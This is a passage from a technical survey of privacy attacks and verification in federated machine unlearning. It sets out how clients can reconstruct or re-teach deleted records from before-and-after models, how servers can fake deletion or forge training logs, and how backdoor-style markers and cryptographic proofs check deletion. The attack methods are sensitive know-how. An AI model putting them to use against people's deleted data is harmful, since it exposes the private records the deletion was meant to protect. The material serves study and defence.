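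In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) recovered deleted records almost perfectly from the difference between linear regression models before and after deletion. Records cannot be recovered this directly from neural networks, but the networks' confidence still changes. If a model was 95% confident about a record before a deletion and is 60% confident afterwards, the record was probably among those deleted.

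*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of membership inference for single servers that retrain from scratch. The attack's score is the probability that it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training data, so guessing scores 0.5. On one decision tree, ordinary membership inference scored close to 0.5, but comparing the models from before and after deletion scored 0.89, so deletion exposed records that had been well hidden.

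The comparison can also expose records that nobody deleted. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, ran an existing membership test on the remaining CIFAR-10 records. It identified 80% of them as training data before the deletion and more than 90% after retraining. These percentages cover only true members, so they would also rise if the test labelled more records as members regardless of whether they were. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect when they deleted a single record, with scores below 0.6 for the remaining ones. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) notes that a user who requests a deletion usually has access to both models and so can also be the attacker.

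### From inference to reconstruction

Sheng and colleagues' attack has three stages. In the first, the attacker trains a classifier to recognise deleted records, using a simulated withdrawal in which it knows which records were deleted. The attacker starts with made-up records and changes their features until the old global model is confident about their class. It splits these records into three groups: those the simulation never uses, those belonging to clients who withdraw, and those belonging to clients who stay. It then trains a small federation on its own machine and unlearns the withdrawing clients.

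The attacker now has its own pair of models and knows whether each record was never used, deleted or retained. For each class, it trains a classifier to predict that status from the two models' confidence scores for a record.

In the second stage, the attacker applies these classifiers to the real pair of global models. It generates random records and keeps those that the old model classifies confidently and that the classifier marks as deleted. Many of these are false positives, so the attacker runs two more checks with the same classifier. It first enters the old model's scores twice, as if the record had stayed in the training data, and expects the output "retained". It then enters the new model's scores twice and expects "never used".

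Suppose the confidence in a record falls from 95% to 60%. The pair (95, 95) looks retained and the pair (60, 60) looks never used, so the attacker keeps the record. If the confidence fell only from 95% to 90%, the pair (90, 90) would probably still look retained, so the attacker would discard the record even if the classifier had first marked it as deleted.

The attacker then refines each candidate $x$ by flipping individual features and keeping the versions with the highest score:

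$$F(x) = \alpha\,P_{\text{before}}(c) + \beta\,P_{\text{deleted}} - \gamma\left(1 - \min_{x'} \text{dist}(x,x')\right)$$

The first term rewards records that the old model confidently assigns to class $c$. The second rewards records that the classifier labels as deleted. The third penalises records that are too close to any record $x'$ the attacker has already refined, so that the attacker doesn't keep producing the same record. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ balance the three terms.

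All of this happens on the attacker's own machine and may take several rounds, during which it sends honest updates. In the third stage it chooses between two attacks. For the relearning attack, it trains on the reconstructed records for many passes with a small learning rate and sends the resulting overfitted updates until the global model has learned them. For the discrimination attack, it minimises

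$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_{\text{benign}}) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(D_{\text{reconstruct}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the usual classification error, $D_{\text{benign}}$ is the attacker's own data and $D_{\text{reconstruct}}$ is the reconstructed data. The minus sign means that training increases the error on the reconstructed records, as gradient ascent does, while the first term keeps the model accurate on the attacker's data. A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack stronger.

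### Relearning works better than discrimination

Sheng and colleagues tested both attacks on two datasets of yes-or-no features. Location has 30 classes and 446 features that record where a user has been, while Purchase100 has 100 classes and 600 features that record what a customer bought. To unlearn data, the server used retraining, FedEraser, subtraction followed by distillation (the method of Wu, Zhu and colleagues), a form of gradient ascent, or RobustFU, which gives informative samples back to the remaining clients during retraining.

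The table shows the model's accuracy on the real deleted records and the accuracy of a two-way membership test on them after relearning. Before the attack, that test scored 50% to 51% everywhere, which is no better than guessing.

| Data | Unlearning method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Membership test after relearning | Accuracy after discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
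| Location | Retraining | 60.6% | 95.0% | 62.9% | 54.4% |
| Location | FedEraser | 58.5% | 98.1% | 64.8% | 53.0% |
| Location | Subtraction and distillation | 56.8% | 99.1% | 72.5% | 52.3% |
| Location | Gradient ascent | 61.0% | 98.4% | 71.3% | 54.7% |
| Location | RobustFU | 60.8% | 97.7% | 60.1% | 55.1% |
| Purchase100 | Retraining | 57.8% | 97.5% | 59.7% | 49.7% |
| Purchase100 | FedEraser | 62.1% | 99.7% | 60.9% | 49.4% |
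| Purchase100 | Subtraction and distillation | 56.6% | 99.8% | 62.7% | 51.3% |
| Purchase100 | Gradient ascent | 62.8% | 96.6% | 59.0% | 52.6% |
| Purchase100 | RobustFU | 61.6% | 98.0% | 57.3% | 54.2% |

Relearning raised accuracy on the deleted records by 34 to 43 percentage points and the membership test's accuracy by 7 to 22 points. The discrimination attack lowered accuracy on the deleted records by 4.5 to 12.7 points and accuracy on ordinary test data by 1.3 to 3.4 points. The difference, 3 to 10 points, is the loss specific to the deleted records. The remaining clients probably hold similar records, so their honest updates would work against the discrimination attack in every round, while nothing in their data conflicts with relearning.

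A hospital that has left the federation might not notice the discrimination attack, because it may no longer use the model. The attack would harm patients at other hospitals who resemble the departed hospital's patients.

The first-stage classifier was right in 62.5% to 80.4% of cases across four datasets. How strong these results are depends on the sizes of the three groups, which Sheng and colleagues do not report alongside them. If the groups were equally large, guessing would be right a third of the time, and the results would be strong. But if 70% of the test records came from clients that stayed, a classifier that always answered "retained" would beat 11 of the 16 results. A similar three-way test by Fu and colleagues gives some reason to think the groups were balanced. Each group in that test was equally likely, and the score on CIFAR-10 after retraining was 62.9%, close to the 65.4%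 that Sheng and colleagues report for the same dataset and method.

The attacks have only been shown on tables of yes-or-no features. For the two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, Sheng and colleagues tested only the classifier, and they assumed that the attacker already had suitable images for the simulation. It is therefore still unknown whether a client could reconstruct and re-teach another hospital's X-rays.

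### Why perfect unlearning does not help

Retraining from scratch removes every trace of the deleted records from the new model, but the attacker still has the old one. The more completely the records' influence is removed, the more clearly the two models differ. On all four datasets in the experiments by Sheng and colleagues, the three-way classifier did best after retraining. Fu and colleagues also found that exact methods often revealed more than approximate ones, although one pruning method revealed nearly as much as retraining or slightly more.

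Certified unlearning leaves the same gap, because its bound does not limit what someone can learn by comparing the new model with the old. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for certain tasks, an attacker who controls only a few records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by requesting deletions. The attack works because the server behaves as if it had retrained. They propose a new security definition that protects the remaining records and still allows sums and statistical learning.

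Unlearning also acts only on past contributions, while the relearning attacker sends new ones, so a test can pass right after deletion and fail later. On Purchase100, a client that tested the retrained model at release would have got a membership score of 49.9%, about what honest retraining should give. After the attack, the same test gave 59.7%. The client might conclude that the server had faked the deletion, even though the server had retrained the model correctly.

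The strength of the classifier doesn't predict how well relearning works. Among the four unlearning methods that Sheng and colleagues compared, the subtraction-and-distillation method revealed the least to the classifier on both Location and Purchase100. Yet relearning raised the membership score most with that method, probably because distillation from the old model left faint traces that the membership test missed and that made relearning easier.

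### Whether the person's own data comes back

The attacker never sees the real records. A Location record has $2^{446}$ possible versions, but each global model returns only 30 confidence scores for it, so many different records can produce nearly the same scores. The search finds records whose scores from the two models resemble those of deleted records, but they may not describe any real person.

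Accuracy on the real deleted records shows that the reconstructions carry useful information about them, but not that the model has relearned particular individuals, since it could have learned what similar customers usually buy. The membership test is better evidence because it measures whether the model treats the deleted records differently from unseen ones. Its score rose in every experiment, though mostly to between 57% and 65%.

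These modest scores are hard to reconcile with accuracies near 100%. A crude membership test could label a record as a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. On Purchase100 after retraining and relearning, this test would correctly label 97.5% of the deleted records. If accuracy on unseen records had stayed at its earlier 63.7%, the test would also correctly label 36.3% of those records as non-members, for an average of 66.9%. The reported test scored only 59.7%, so either it was weaker than the crude test or the attack also raised accuracy on unseen records, to at least 78%. In the second case, much of what the model regained was general knowledge about similar people. Test accuracy after relearning would show which explanation is right, but Sheng and colleagues' main results give it only for the discrimination attack.

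The baselines do suggest that more specific information also returns. One baseline generated records using only the old model's confidence, not the new model's. Relearning those records raised the membership score less than the full attack did. Comparing the two models therefore steered the attacker towards the deleted data, even if it did not recover the actual records.

### Recovering deleted sums exactly

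A more precise attack appeared in September 2026. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* shows how a client can recover what another client deleted by sending the server contributions of its own choosing. The target is the protocol described earlier, whose fixed feature network is called a frozen encoder. From its two stored matrices of sums, the server calculates the classifier $W$ as

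$$W = (S + \gamma I)^{-1} G$$

where $S$ holds sums of products between features, $G$ holds sums that link features to labels, and $\gamma I$ adds a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Clients see $W$ but not $S$ or $G$.

With one feature and one class, all of these become single numbers. Let $A = S + \gamma$ be 20 and $G$ be 12, so that $W$ is 0.6. The attacker adds 4 to $G$ and sees $W$ rise to 0.8. Since adding 4 raised $W$ by 0.2, $A$ is $4/0.2 = 20$ and $G$ was $0.6 \times 20 = 12$. The attacker then subtracts the 4 it added.

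Next, someone deletes a record whose feature is 2. This lowers $A$ by $2^2 = 4$ and $G$ by 2, so $W$ becomes $10/16 = 0.625$. The attacker adds 4 to $G$ again and sees $W$ rise to 0.875. The change of 0.25 gives $A = 16$ and $G = 10$. By subtracting these from the earlier values, the attacker learns that the deletion removed 4 from $A$ and 2 from $G$, so the deleted feature was 2. The attacker can also send 4 and 2 back to the server as a new contribution, which restores the old classifier exactly.

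Attacking a model with real features takes more probes. With 512 features and ten classes, each response reveals at most ten new directions, so the attacker needs at least 52 responses before the deletion and 52 after it. In the experiments with random probes, the attack always failed with 51 responses and always succeeded with 52. It then recovered the label of every deleted image in 100 trials on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. When the server deleted the ten MNIST classes one after another, accuracy should have fallen to 9.8%, but an attacker that sent back each deleted class kept it at 97.15%.

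What the attacker learns depends on how much was deleted. If a single record was deleted, the attacker recovers its label and features, from which a second network can sometimes produce a rough image. If a whole client's data was deleted, the attacker recovers only totals, which generally do not identify individual records. It can still put those totals back into the model, which restores the client's real contribution, whereas Sheng and colleagues' attacker teaches the model an imitation.

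The attack works only under these conditions:

- The encoder stays frozen and the server returns the complete classifier after every change.
- No other client changes the sums while the attacker is probing, and exactly one deletion takes place between the two sets of probes.
- The server does not check who owns a record or whether a client has submitted it before.

The second condition is probably the hardest to meet in a busy federation, where the attacker would recover only the combined effect of several changes. Ownership checks would not stop a client from learning through valid additions of its own data. In tests, an attacker using this method made 104 additions before the deletion and 104 after it, and again recovered every label. About half the simulated clients had data varied enough to try this. However, the attacker resubmitted records already in the sums, so a check for duplicates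 would have blocked the attack. It has not yet been tested with new records.

### Limiting what a deletion reveals

Some defences that work for an online service fail in a federation. A service can return only the predicted label, which made the test by Chen, Zhang and colleagues little better than guessing. It can also rescale its confidence scores so that they look less certain. A client that holds the model's weights can calculate the original scores, so the defence has to change the model or the timing of its releases.

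Adding noise is the best-understood defence. Differential privacy does this throughout training and limits how much any single record can change the model, with the same kind of $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ bound as certified unlearning. Dropout needs less computation. It switches off random neurons during training, which makes the model memorise less. Fu and colleagues compared these defences on a single server that retrained a small CIFAR-10 classifier. Random guessing would score about 33% on their three-way test.

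| Defence | Three-way test | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Labels only | 53.3% | 68.0% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 5$ | 34.6% | 49.8% |
| Differential privacy, $\epsilon = 2$ | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Differential privacy stopped the attack but lowered the model's accuracy by 18 to 21 percentage points. Dropout lowered accuracy by about 5 points, and the attacker's test remained useful. On a second dataset, CINIC-10, dropout lowered accuracy by less than one point, but the test still scored 58.4%.

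The server has to add noise from the start of training. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) shows that deleted records can be private only if the records still in the model are private too. A server that adds noise only when it deletes data, as SIFU does, has already given every client a noiseless old model to compare with the new one. A guarantee for single records also gives little protection to a client that withdraws completely, because the bound grows from $\epsilon$ to $k\epsilon$ for $k$ records. For a client with 1,000 records, an $\epsilon$ of 2 becomes 2,000.

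Sending the classifier at lower precision reduces accuracy much less, but the protection depends on the attack. When the server in the probing study rounded the classifier from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers, none of 10,000 test predictions changed on either dataset. Attackers using their own images then recovered only 9.8% of labels on MNIST and 36.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Attackers using invented contributions still recovered 92% and 100%, so rounding is useful mainly alongside an ownership check.

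A server can also process several deletions together. In experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, the attack's score against a logistic regression model fell from 0.972 for a single deletion to 0.842 when the server removed 0.2% of the records at once. Adding the same number of new records alongside the deletions helped less, with a score of 0.940. Batching delays deletions, and the one-month legal deadline limits how long a server can wait. It also hides an individual among the other deleted records, but it doesn't hide the batch itself. Fu and colleagues found that their test became more accurate as the deleted share grew, because larger deletions changed the model's predictions more. Sheng and colleagues' attack succeeded against withdrawing clients, whose data already forms a large batch.

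Releasing fewer models has a similar effect. Clients that miss the versions in between see the changes from several deletions combined. But with up to ten unseen versions, the score against logistic regression stayed at 0.84 or above. Clients also need the current model to train, so a server cannot withhold it for long without stopping the federation. The probing study suggests answering less often or releasing only part of the classifier, but does not test either. None of these measures protects the deleted data from the server, which can attempt its own reconstruction from the updates it receives, as *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) shows.

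The server could instead try to detect the relearning. A history check such as FLDetector's might reveal it, because updates overfitted to a small set of artificial records should differ from the attacker's earlier updates. The server would have to keep checking well after the recovery rounds, because the attacker may spend several rounds on reconstruction. False alarms are likely, since honest clients' updates also change once the model has lost part of its knowledge. Sheng and colleagues' main experiments include no such defence, so its success rate is unknown.

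The departing client can notice relearning more easily, because it knows the deleted records and can repeat its membership test weeks later. It can do this only if it still has access to the model and has kept the records. A hospital that has erased a patient's file to honour the same deletion request can no longer run the test.

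## How a server can fake deletion and what a departing client can test

If a hospital that has left the federation finds traces of its records in the global model, another client may have reintroduced them, or the server may never have removed them. A server can fake deletion in several ways.

| What the server does | What it gains | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model and reports success | Saves computing time and keeps the model's accuracy | A marker that still works |
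| Suppresses only what the client will test | Passes the check with less work | A test the server did not expect |
| Shows the client a cleaned model and uses another | Keeps the more accurate model in service | Comparing copies with other clients |
| Cleans the model but keeps old models and updates | Can go back to the old model later | An inspection of its storage |

A server has the most incentive to keep the old model when the departing client has unusual data. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) removed a tenth of the training data from a CIFAR-10 classifier on a single server. In an ordinary removal, retraining lowered the F1 score on test images from 85.3 to 83.1. When the deleted records came disproportionately from some classes, retraining lowered it from 85.4 to 65.2. A server losing its only cancer centre therefore has much more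 to gain from cheating than a server losing one of several similar hospitals.

A server may keep old models without intending fraud. FedRecover, for example, needs the global models from the original training, which included the departed client. But a server that keeps these models can restore the client's influence at any time, and no test of the new model would reveal that the old ones exist.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, made a false deletion promise of this sort in a case that did not involve federated learning. It told users that deactivating their accounts would delete their photos and videos. According to a US Federal Trade Commission complaint, its practice until at least October 2019 was to keep them indefinitely. A settlement announced in January 2021 required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, as well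 as the face-recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A federated server does not hold clients' raw data, but it can preserve a client's influence in a similar way by keeping old models and updates.

### Testing for a marker

A client can put a marker in its data to test later whether the server deleted it. In *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020), users of a single-server service add a secret trigger, such as four coloured pixels, to some of their images and give those images a label they choose. If the server later deletes the user's data, the model should stop associating the trigger with that label.

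Suppose the marker works on 90% of test images if the server keeps the data and on 10% if it deletes them. The client tests ten images and suspects a false deletion if the marker works on five or more. The probability of doubting an honest server is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{10-k} \approx 0.16\%$$

and the probability that a fake deletion passes is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{10}{k}\,0.9^k\,0.1^{10-k} \approx 0.015\%$$

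The client has to estimate both rates itself. It can measure the first by testing the marker shortly before it requests deletion, and the second by testing a random trigger that was not used in training. If it skips the first measurement, it can't tell a successful deletion from a marker the model never learned.

In the experiments, 5% of users marked half their data. With 30 test images, both error rates were below 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the marker worked on 95.67% of images when the server kept the data and on 7.75% when the server had never trained on that data.

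Sommer and colleagues also tested a server that keeps the data but tries to remove any backdoors with Neural Cleanse. This reduced the marker's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 75.90%, but a user who accepted a 0.1% risk of a false accusation would still have missed the fake deletion only about once in seven million tests.

A client can make up for a weakened marker by testing more images. If the server in the example reduces the marker's success rate from 90% to 50%, a fake deletion passes the ten-image test 38% of the time. With 30 images and a threshold of ten successes, it passes only 2.1% of the time, and the chance of wrongly suspecting an honest server is about 0.05%.

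A server that recognises the client or the marker can answer queries with a model trained without the client's data, and testing more images does not help the client detect this. The marker then works 10% of the time, and the fake deletion passes 99.84% of the time, exactly as often as a real one. Sommer and colleagues therefore assume that the server cannot tell who is asking, and suggest that users send queries through an anonymous channel.

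A federated client receives the model's weights, so it can run the test on its own machine, where the server cannot see the queries. The server could still send it a different model from everyone else's. The client can check for this by comparing a hash of its copy with another client's. That comparison does not cover a model that the server offers to outside customers, which the client would have to query anonymously.

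### How VeriFi checks a withdrawal

In *VERIFI*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022) adapted marker tests to federated learning. In their procedure, VeriFi, the departing client first tells the server that it wants to leave. It then trains its local model on the markers, sends the marked update, and tells the server to start unlearning. The client keeps downloading the global model for an agreed number of rounds and compares the marker's effect before and after the removal. If the change reaches a threshold, the client accepts the removal and leaves. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the client marked its data in round 110, the server began unlearning in round 120, and the checks could continue until round 200.

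A long checking period makes the result more certain, but it also gives the departing client new versions of a model it may no longer be helping to train. Gao and colleagues suggest that the members of a federation agree on the length of this period beforehand.

They compared five kinds of marker. The table shows how much each one changed the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points.

| Marker | Sign that the server removed the data | Time | Accuracy |
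|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor trigger | The trigger stops working | 264 s | −0.53 |
| Bits hidden in the weights | The client can no longer read the bits | 90 s | −1.64 |
| Altered images near the border between two classes | The model misclassifies them again | 142 s | −1.54 |
| Records whose error varies most during training | Their error starts to vary again | 10 s | −2.73 |
| Records the model gets wrong | The error on them rises | 100 s | −2.82 |

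The last kind gave the clearest results. The client looks at the 10% of its records with the highest error and picks those from the most common class, such as handwritten sevens that the model mistakes for twos. It relabels these sevens as twos and trains on them, which lowers the error. Removing the client should raise the error again.

Gao and colleagues tested these markers with seven unlearning methods:

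- retraining from scratch, or from a saved model
- three methods that subtract the client's updates, one of them based on FedEraser
- adding noise to the client's update
- scale-to-unlearn, their own method, which shrinks the client's update to a tenth of its size.

Retraining from scratch removed the markers best but took 8,158 seconds. Restarting from a saved model took 930 seconds and used 1,760 MB of storage. Adding noise took only 17 seconds but lowered accuracy by 6.26 points. The three subtraction methods had little effect on the best markers. Gao and colleagues recommend scale-to-unlearn together with the relabelled records, because this method took 22 seconds, used 44 MB and left accuracy almost unchanged.

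That recommendation is doubtful, because scale-to-unlearn may remove the marker without removing the client's earlier influence. The method also replaces the other clients' updates with the step from the current model back to an earlier global model. That earlier model was saved when unlearning first became available, which was round 40 on CIFAR-10. With ten clients in a round, the printed formula moves the global model about nine tenths of the way back to round 40. The marker dates from round 110, so it largely disappears, but what the model learned from the client in the first 40 rounds can remain.

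### Passing the test without deleting the data

VeriFi assumes a trusted server. A dishonest server would know from the early notice that the marker is in the client's latest updates. It could restore a model saved just before the notice and continue training from there, which would remove the marker but keep almost everything else the client had contributed.

Gao and colleagues showed this weakness in an experiment where the cheat was another client rather than the server. After the server retrained honestly, the malicious client sent back an old copy of the global model. If the copy came from the marking period, the marker returned and the departing client noticed, but a copy from outside that period left the marker score unchanged and the departing client accepted the deletion. Gao and colleagues did not test a malicious server because they thought it would be unwilling to lose the other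 clients' newer updates, though a server that goes back only a few rounds would lose very little.

Marking data from the start of training would make this trick harder, since the server would have to undo many more rounds to remove the marker. In the experiments, a backdoor marker also gave a stronger signal when the client planted it in round 10 than in round 110 or 210. The client would have to keep the marked records in its training data and check now and then that the marker still works.

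Markers also fade once the client stops training. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor marker worked on 84.8% of images around the time of marking but only 30.4% by the end of training, even though the server had removed nothing. With ten images and a threshold of five, a server that did nothing would pass the test at that point about 84% of the time. The client should therefore run the marker test soon after the claimed removal. A later test is still useful for detecting relearning, but a low score by then is weak evidence that the server removed anything.

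A server can also train the model to pass a particular test. *Really Unlearned?* (2024) considers a provider that knows which records a user wants removed, works out how the model would respond to them after a real deletion, and fine-tunes it to respond that way. The paper's countermeasure uses pairs of records in which one influences the model's answer on the other. The user requests deletion of the first record and tests the second, so adjusting the answer on the deleted record is not enough to pass. This works only while the provider does not know which records are paired.

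### Testing records that have no marker

Markers work only if the client adds them before training. If a patient withdraws consent for a scan that the hospital never marked, the hospital can test only the scan itself. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) criticises earlier schemes for this reason and proposes a test that requires no changes to the data before training, but the test is for a service run by a single provider.

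In federated learning, Gao and colleagues tried four measures on the departing client's unmarked records, including the model's accuracy and its error. None worked for all seven unlearning methods, and only retraining from scratch and adding noise were fairly easy to recognise. Those two methods also reduced the model's overall accuracy most, by 4.17 and 6.26 points. The measures may therefore have detected only that the model had become worse overall. If so, a server could pass the test by adding noise without deleting anything.

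Membership inference did not work either. It labelled about the same number of the client's records as members whether the model had been fully retrained or the client had never left. The likely reason is that 100 clients held similar data, so the retrained model had still learned from records like the departed client's. In the FedEraser experiment on census data, which had only 20 clients, the score dropped clearly after retraining. A client with rare data might also get a clearer result, although making the clients' data more different helped little in the VeriFi experiments, where four of the seven methods still produced no obvious change.

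Membership inference is therefore a poor basis for accusing a server of faking deletion. A low score is also weak evidence that the server deleted the record, because the model may never have memorised it, so the client needs to compare the score with one from before the deletion request.

### Why the model alone cannot prove deletion

A more basic objection is that training with a record and training without it can produce the same model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends own identical bricks, nobody can tell from the castle whose bricks were used.

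The same thing can happen in each step of training. Most models learn from small batches of records, and each step depends only on the average gradient of the batch. For example, a model might have one parameter that moves halfway towards the average of each batch. If the parameter is 3 and the batch contains the values 2 and 8, the parameter moves to 4. A batch containing 4 and 6 has the same average, so it also moves the parameter to 4.

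This lets a server falsify a training log. Suppose an auditor asks for every intermediate model and the batch used for each step, then repeats the steps to see whether the results match. If the owner of the 8 requests deletion, the server can replace the batch of 2 and 8 in the log with 4 and 6. The results still match and the 8 no longer appears in the log, but the model has not changed. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. For real data, their method samples many batches from the remaining records and picks the one whose step comes closest to the original.

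"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither the final model nor the series of models leading to it can prove that a record was absent from the training data, so an auditor can check only the procedure the server followed. This applies to certified unlearning too, since its bound holds only if the server ran the certified algorithm.

Despite this objection, marker tests can expose a server that did nothing. A model without the client's data should not respond to four random pixels with one particular label, so a marker that still works is strong evidence that the data are in the model, either because the server kept them or because someone taught them to the model again. If the marker stops working, that is much weaker evidence of deletion.

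### Detecting a forged log

Forging a log convincingly is harder than the four-record example suggests. Repeating a training step never gives exactly the same numbers on different hardware, so an auditor has to allow for small errors. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured these errors. At the usual 32-bit precision, repeating a step on the same graphics card changed the weights by no more than about 0.000001 in total. When every record in a batch had to be replaced, the errors from forging were at least 10,000 times as large.

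Replacing one record in a large batch is easier. The forging error in that case ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the normal error, depending on the record and the stage of training. With the low-precision bfloat16 format, the error was sometimes no larger than normal. Records that are difficult for the model were harder to replace, because they have large gradients that few other records can reproduce. This helps a hospital with unusual cases. The server also has to forge every step that used the record, so a single bad match can expose the forgery.

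The auditor has to set an error limit that allows for differences in hardware. In one test, repeating a step on the same card gave an error of about 0.00000001, but using a different card gave up to 0.000001. An auditor who based the limit on the first figure would reject an honest server that had trained on other hardware. Suliman and colleagues found that the error disappears if the auditor uses the same hardware and software and turns off an automatic speed optimisation. In an earlier study, Baluta and colleagues wanted auditors to demand zero error in every case, which is possible only when the original equipment is available.

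A server could try to invent records that match the original gradient more closely. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, show that such records are extremely rare. Under certain smoothness conditions, the volume of records that match a gradient to within $\epsilon$ shrinks at least as fast as

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features in a record and $r$ is the number of directions in which changing the record barely changes its gradient. If $d-r$ is 10, making the match ten times as close reduces the bound by a factor of 100,000. A random record is therefore very unlikely to match. A cheating server doesn't choose at random, but Dixit and colleagues argue that the records it finds would look unnatural, so an auditor could identify them by comparing them with ordinary data.

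Both replies assume that an auditor can see the batches. In a federation, the server never sees them, and its log contains only the clients' updates. The remaining clients could check whether the updates listed under their names are the ones they sent, but nobody could look for unnatural records without access to the clients' data.

### How fragile verification is

Zhang and colleagues present two ways for a single server to pass checks while supposedly keeping what it learned from deleted data. The easier method edits the old training log, replacing each deleted record with the most similar remaining record of the same class and slightly changing the stored models so that the log looks new. The other method does retrain the model without the deleted records, but replaces them with records that should have a similar effect.

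The table shows results on CIFAR-10. The F1 scores come from an experiment that removed a tenth of the data, and the last column comes from a separate test that used Sommer and colleagues' marker method.

| Method | F1 on deleted images | F1 on test images | Chance of passing the marker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 100.0 | 85.3 | Practically 0 |
| Honest retraining | 83.6 | 83.1 | 99.8% |
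| Retraining with chosen replacements | 82.4 to 83.8 | 81.9 to 83.1 | 99.7% |
| Edited log | 100.0 | 85.2 | Practically 0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that verification is fragile, but these results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. Editing the log preserves everything the model learned from the deleted data, but the marker test catches it almost every time. The edited log's errors were mostly just below 0.001, which would pass a lenient auditor but is far above the normal hardware error that Suliman and colleagues measured at 32-bit precision. Retraining with chosen replacements passes both checks, but it took slightly longer than honest retraining. The resulting model also did no better on the deleted images, except for a small advantage in one version on MNIST (98.2 compared with 96.4).

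The results show that a marker test and a log catch different kinds of cheating. A server that suppresses the marker may pass the client's test but would still have to produce a log that accounts for the new model, and a server with a forged log would still have to get rid of the marker.

A dishonest server may go beyond these methods. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification, assumes a provider that can change the training data, the updates, the logs and the final model. Nguyen and colleagues add that no test of the finished model can show that the server ran the promised procedure. Some newer work therefore uses cryptographic evidence. *zkUnlearner* includes countermeasures against the random search by Thudi and colleagues and the nearest-record replacement by Zhang and colleagues. *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*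 lets the departing client check the server's result against hashes of the clients' updates.

### When a marker looks like an attack

A trigger-based marker works like a backdoor, so a server that defends itself against backdoors may remove the marker. In the VeriFi experiments on CIFAR-10, the backdoor marker worked on 84.8% of images under plain averaging but on only 6.2% under Krum and 9.8% under the median. Full retraining then reduced all three rates to zero, but under Krum and the median there had been almost nothing to remove. *TruVRF* (2024) raises the same objection for single servers, where defences applied during training can also break the test. A detector such as SURA might even lead the server to expel a client for planting a marker to check that its data is deleted.

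The relabelled records survived much better. The change in error after retraining was 15.8 under plain averaging, 11.1 under Krum and 15.0 under the median. Gao and colleagues call this marker non-invasive because it adds no trigger, but it reduced accuracy more than any other marker. The client also deliberately trains the shared model on wrong labels, which is a common way to poison a model. The marker's survival suggests that Krum and the median would let through a small poisoning attack of the same kind.

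Backdoor markers can also harm the other clients if the deletion fails. On MNIST, the marker still worked on 56% to 59% of images after the three subtraction methods, about as often as when the server removed nothing. The test correctly showed that unlearning had failed, but the remaining clients were left with a backdoored model and without the client that knew the trigger.

Because the trigger has to stay secret, an attacker can plant a real backdoor and claim it was a marker if the server finds it. A dishonest server can also answer a justified complaint by accusing the client of poisoning the model. An independent auditor could help settle such disputes if clients registered their triggers and target labels with it before training. The auditor could also reject dangerous labels. In a diagnostic network, for instance, it might allow a trigger that makes the model label an image unreadable,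 but not one that makes it label a patient healthy. The server would still have to exempt registered markers from its filters without learning what they are, and neither VeriFi nor the test by Sommer and colleagues provides a way to do that.

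## Proofs that the server carried out the deletion

A marker test examines the finished model and infers from its behaviour what the server did. The alternative is evidence about the computation itself: which updates went in, which steps the server ran and what came out. A departing hospital needs such evidence for three separate claims:

- The server ran the deletion procedure it had promised.
- The resulting model is the one now in use.
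- No other copy of the old model or of the hospital's updates survives.

A proof of the first claim does not establish the other two.

| Technique | Server ran the procedure | Resulting model is in use | No other copy survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic hashes, which let clients check the server's arithmetic | Yes, for adding and subtracting updates | Only for the copy that the departing client checks | No |
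| Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a program ran correctly without revealing its data | Yes, for the whole procedure | Yes, if clients compare the model they receive with the hash in the proof | No |
| Trusted hardware, which runs code that the server cannot alter | Partly, by showing which code the machine loaded | Only if the hardware also signs or serves the model | No, except for data that never leave the hardware |
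| Shared ledgers, which keep a lasting record | No, only what the server reported | Partly, by letting clients compare hashes | No |

### Who checks what

Nguyen and colleagues divide verification among several parties in a framework called VeriFUL. The departing client checks that its influence is gone, and the remaining clients check that their own contributions are intact. The service provider supplies the evidence, such as proofs, signed hardware reports and logs. An independent auditor can repeat the checks and certify the result. If the departing client does the removal on its own machine, as with gradient ascent, it has to prove to the others that it removed only its own data.

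VeriFUL distinguishes correctness, meaning the server followed the procedure exactly, from completeness, meaning the influence is gone. In the earlier five-client example, a server that subtracts the fifth client's updates without a mistake gets 0.4, while retraining gives 0.75, so the deletion is correct but incomplete. Cryptographic proofs establish only correctness, so a client still has to judge whether the agreed procedure is good enough.

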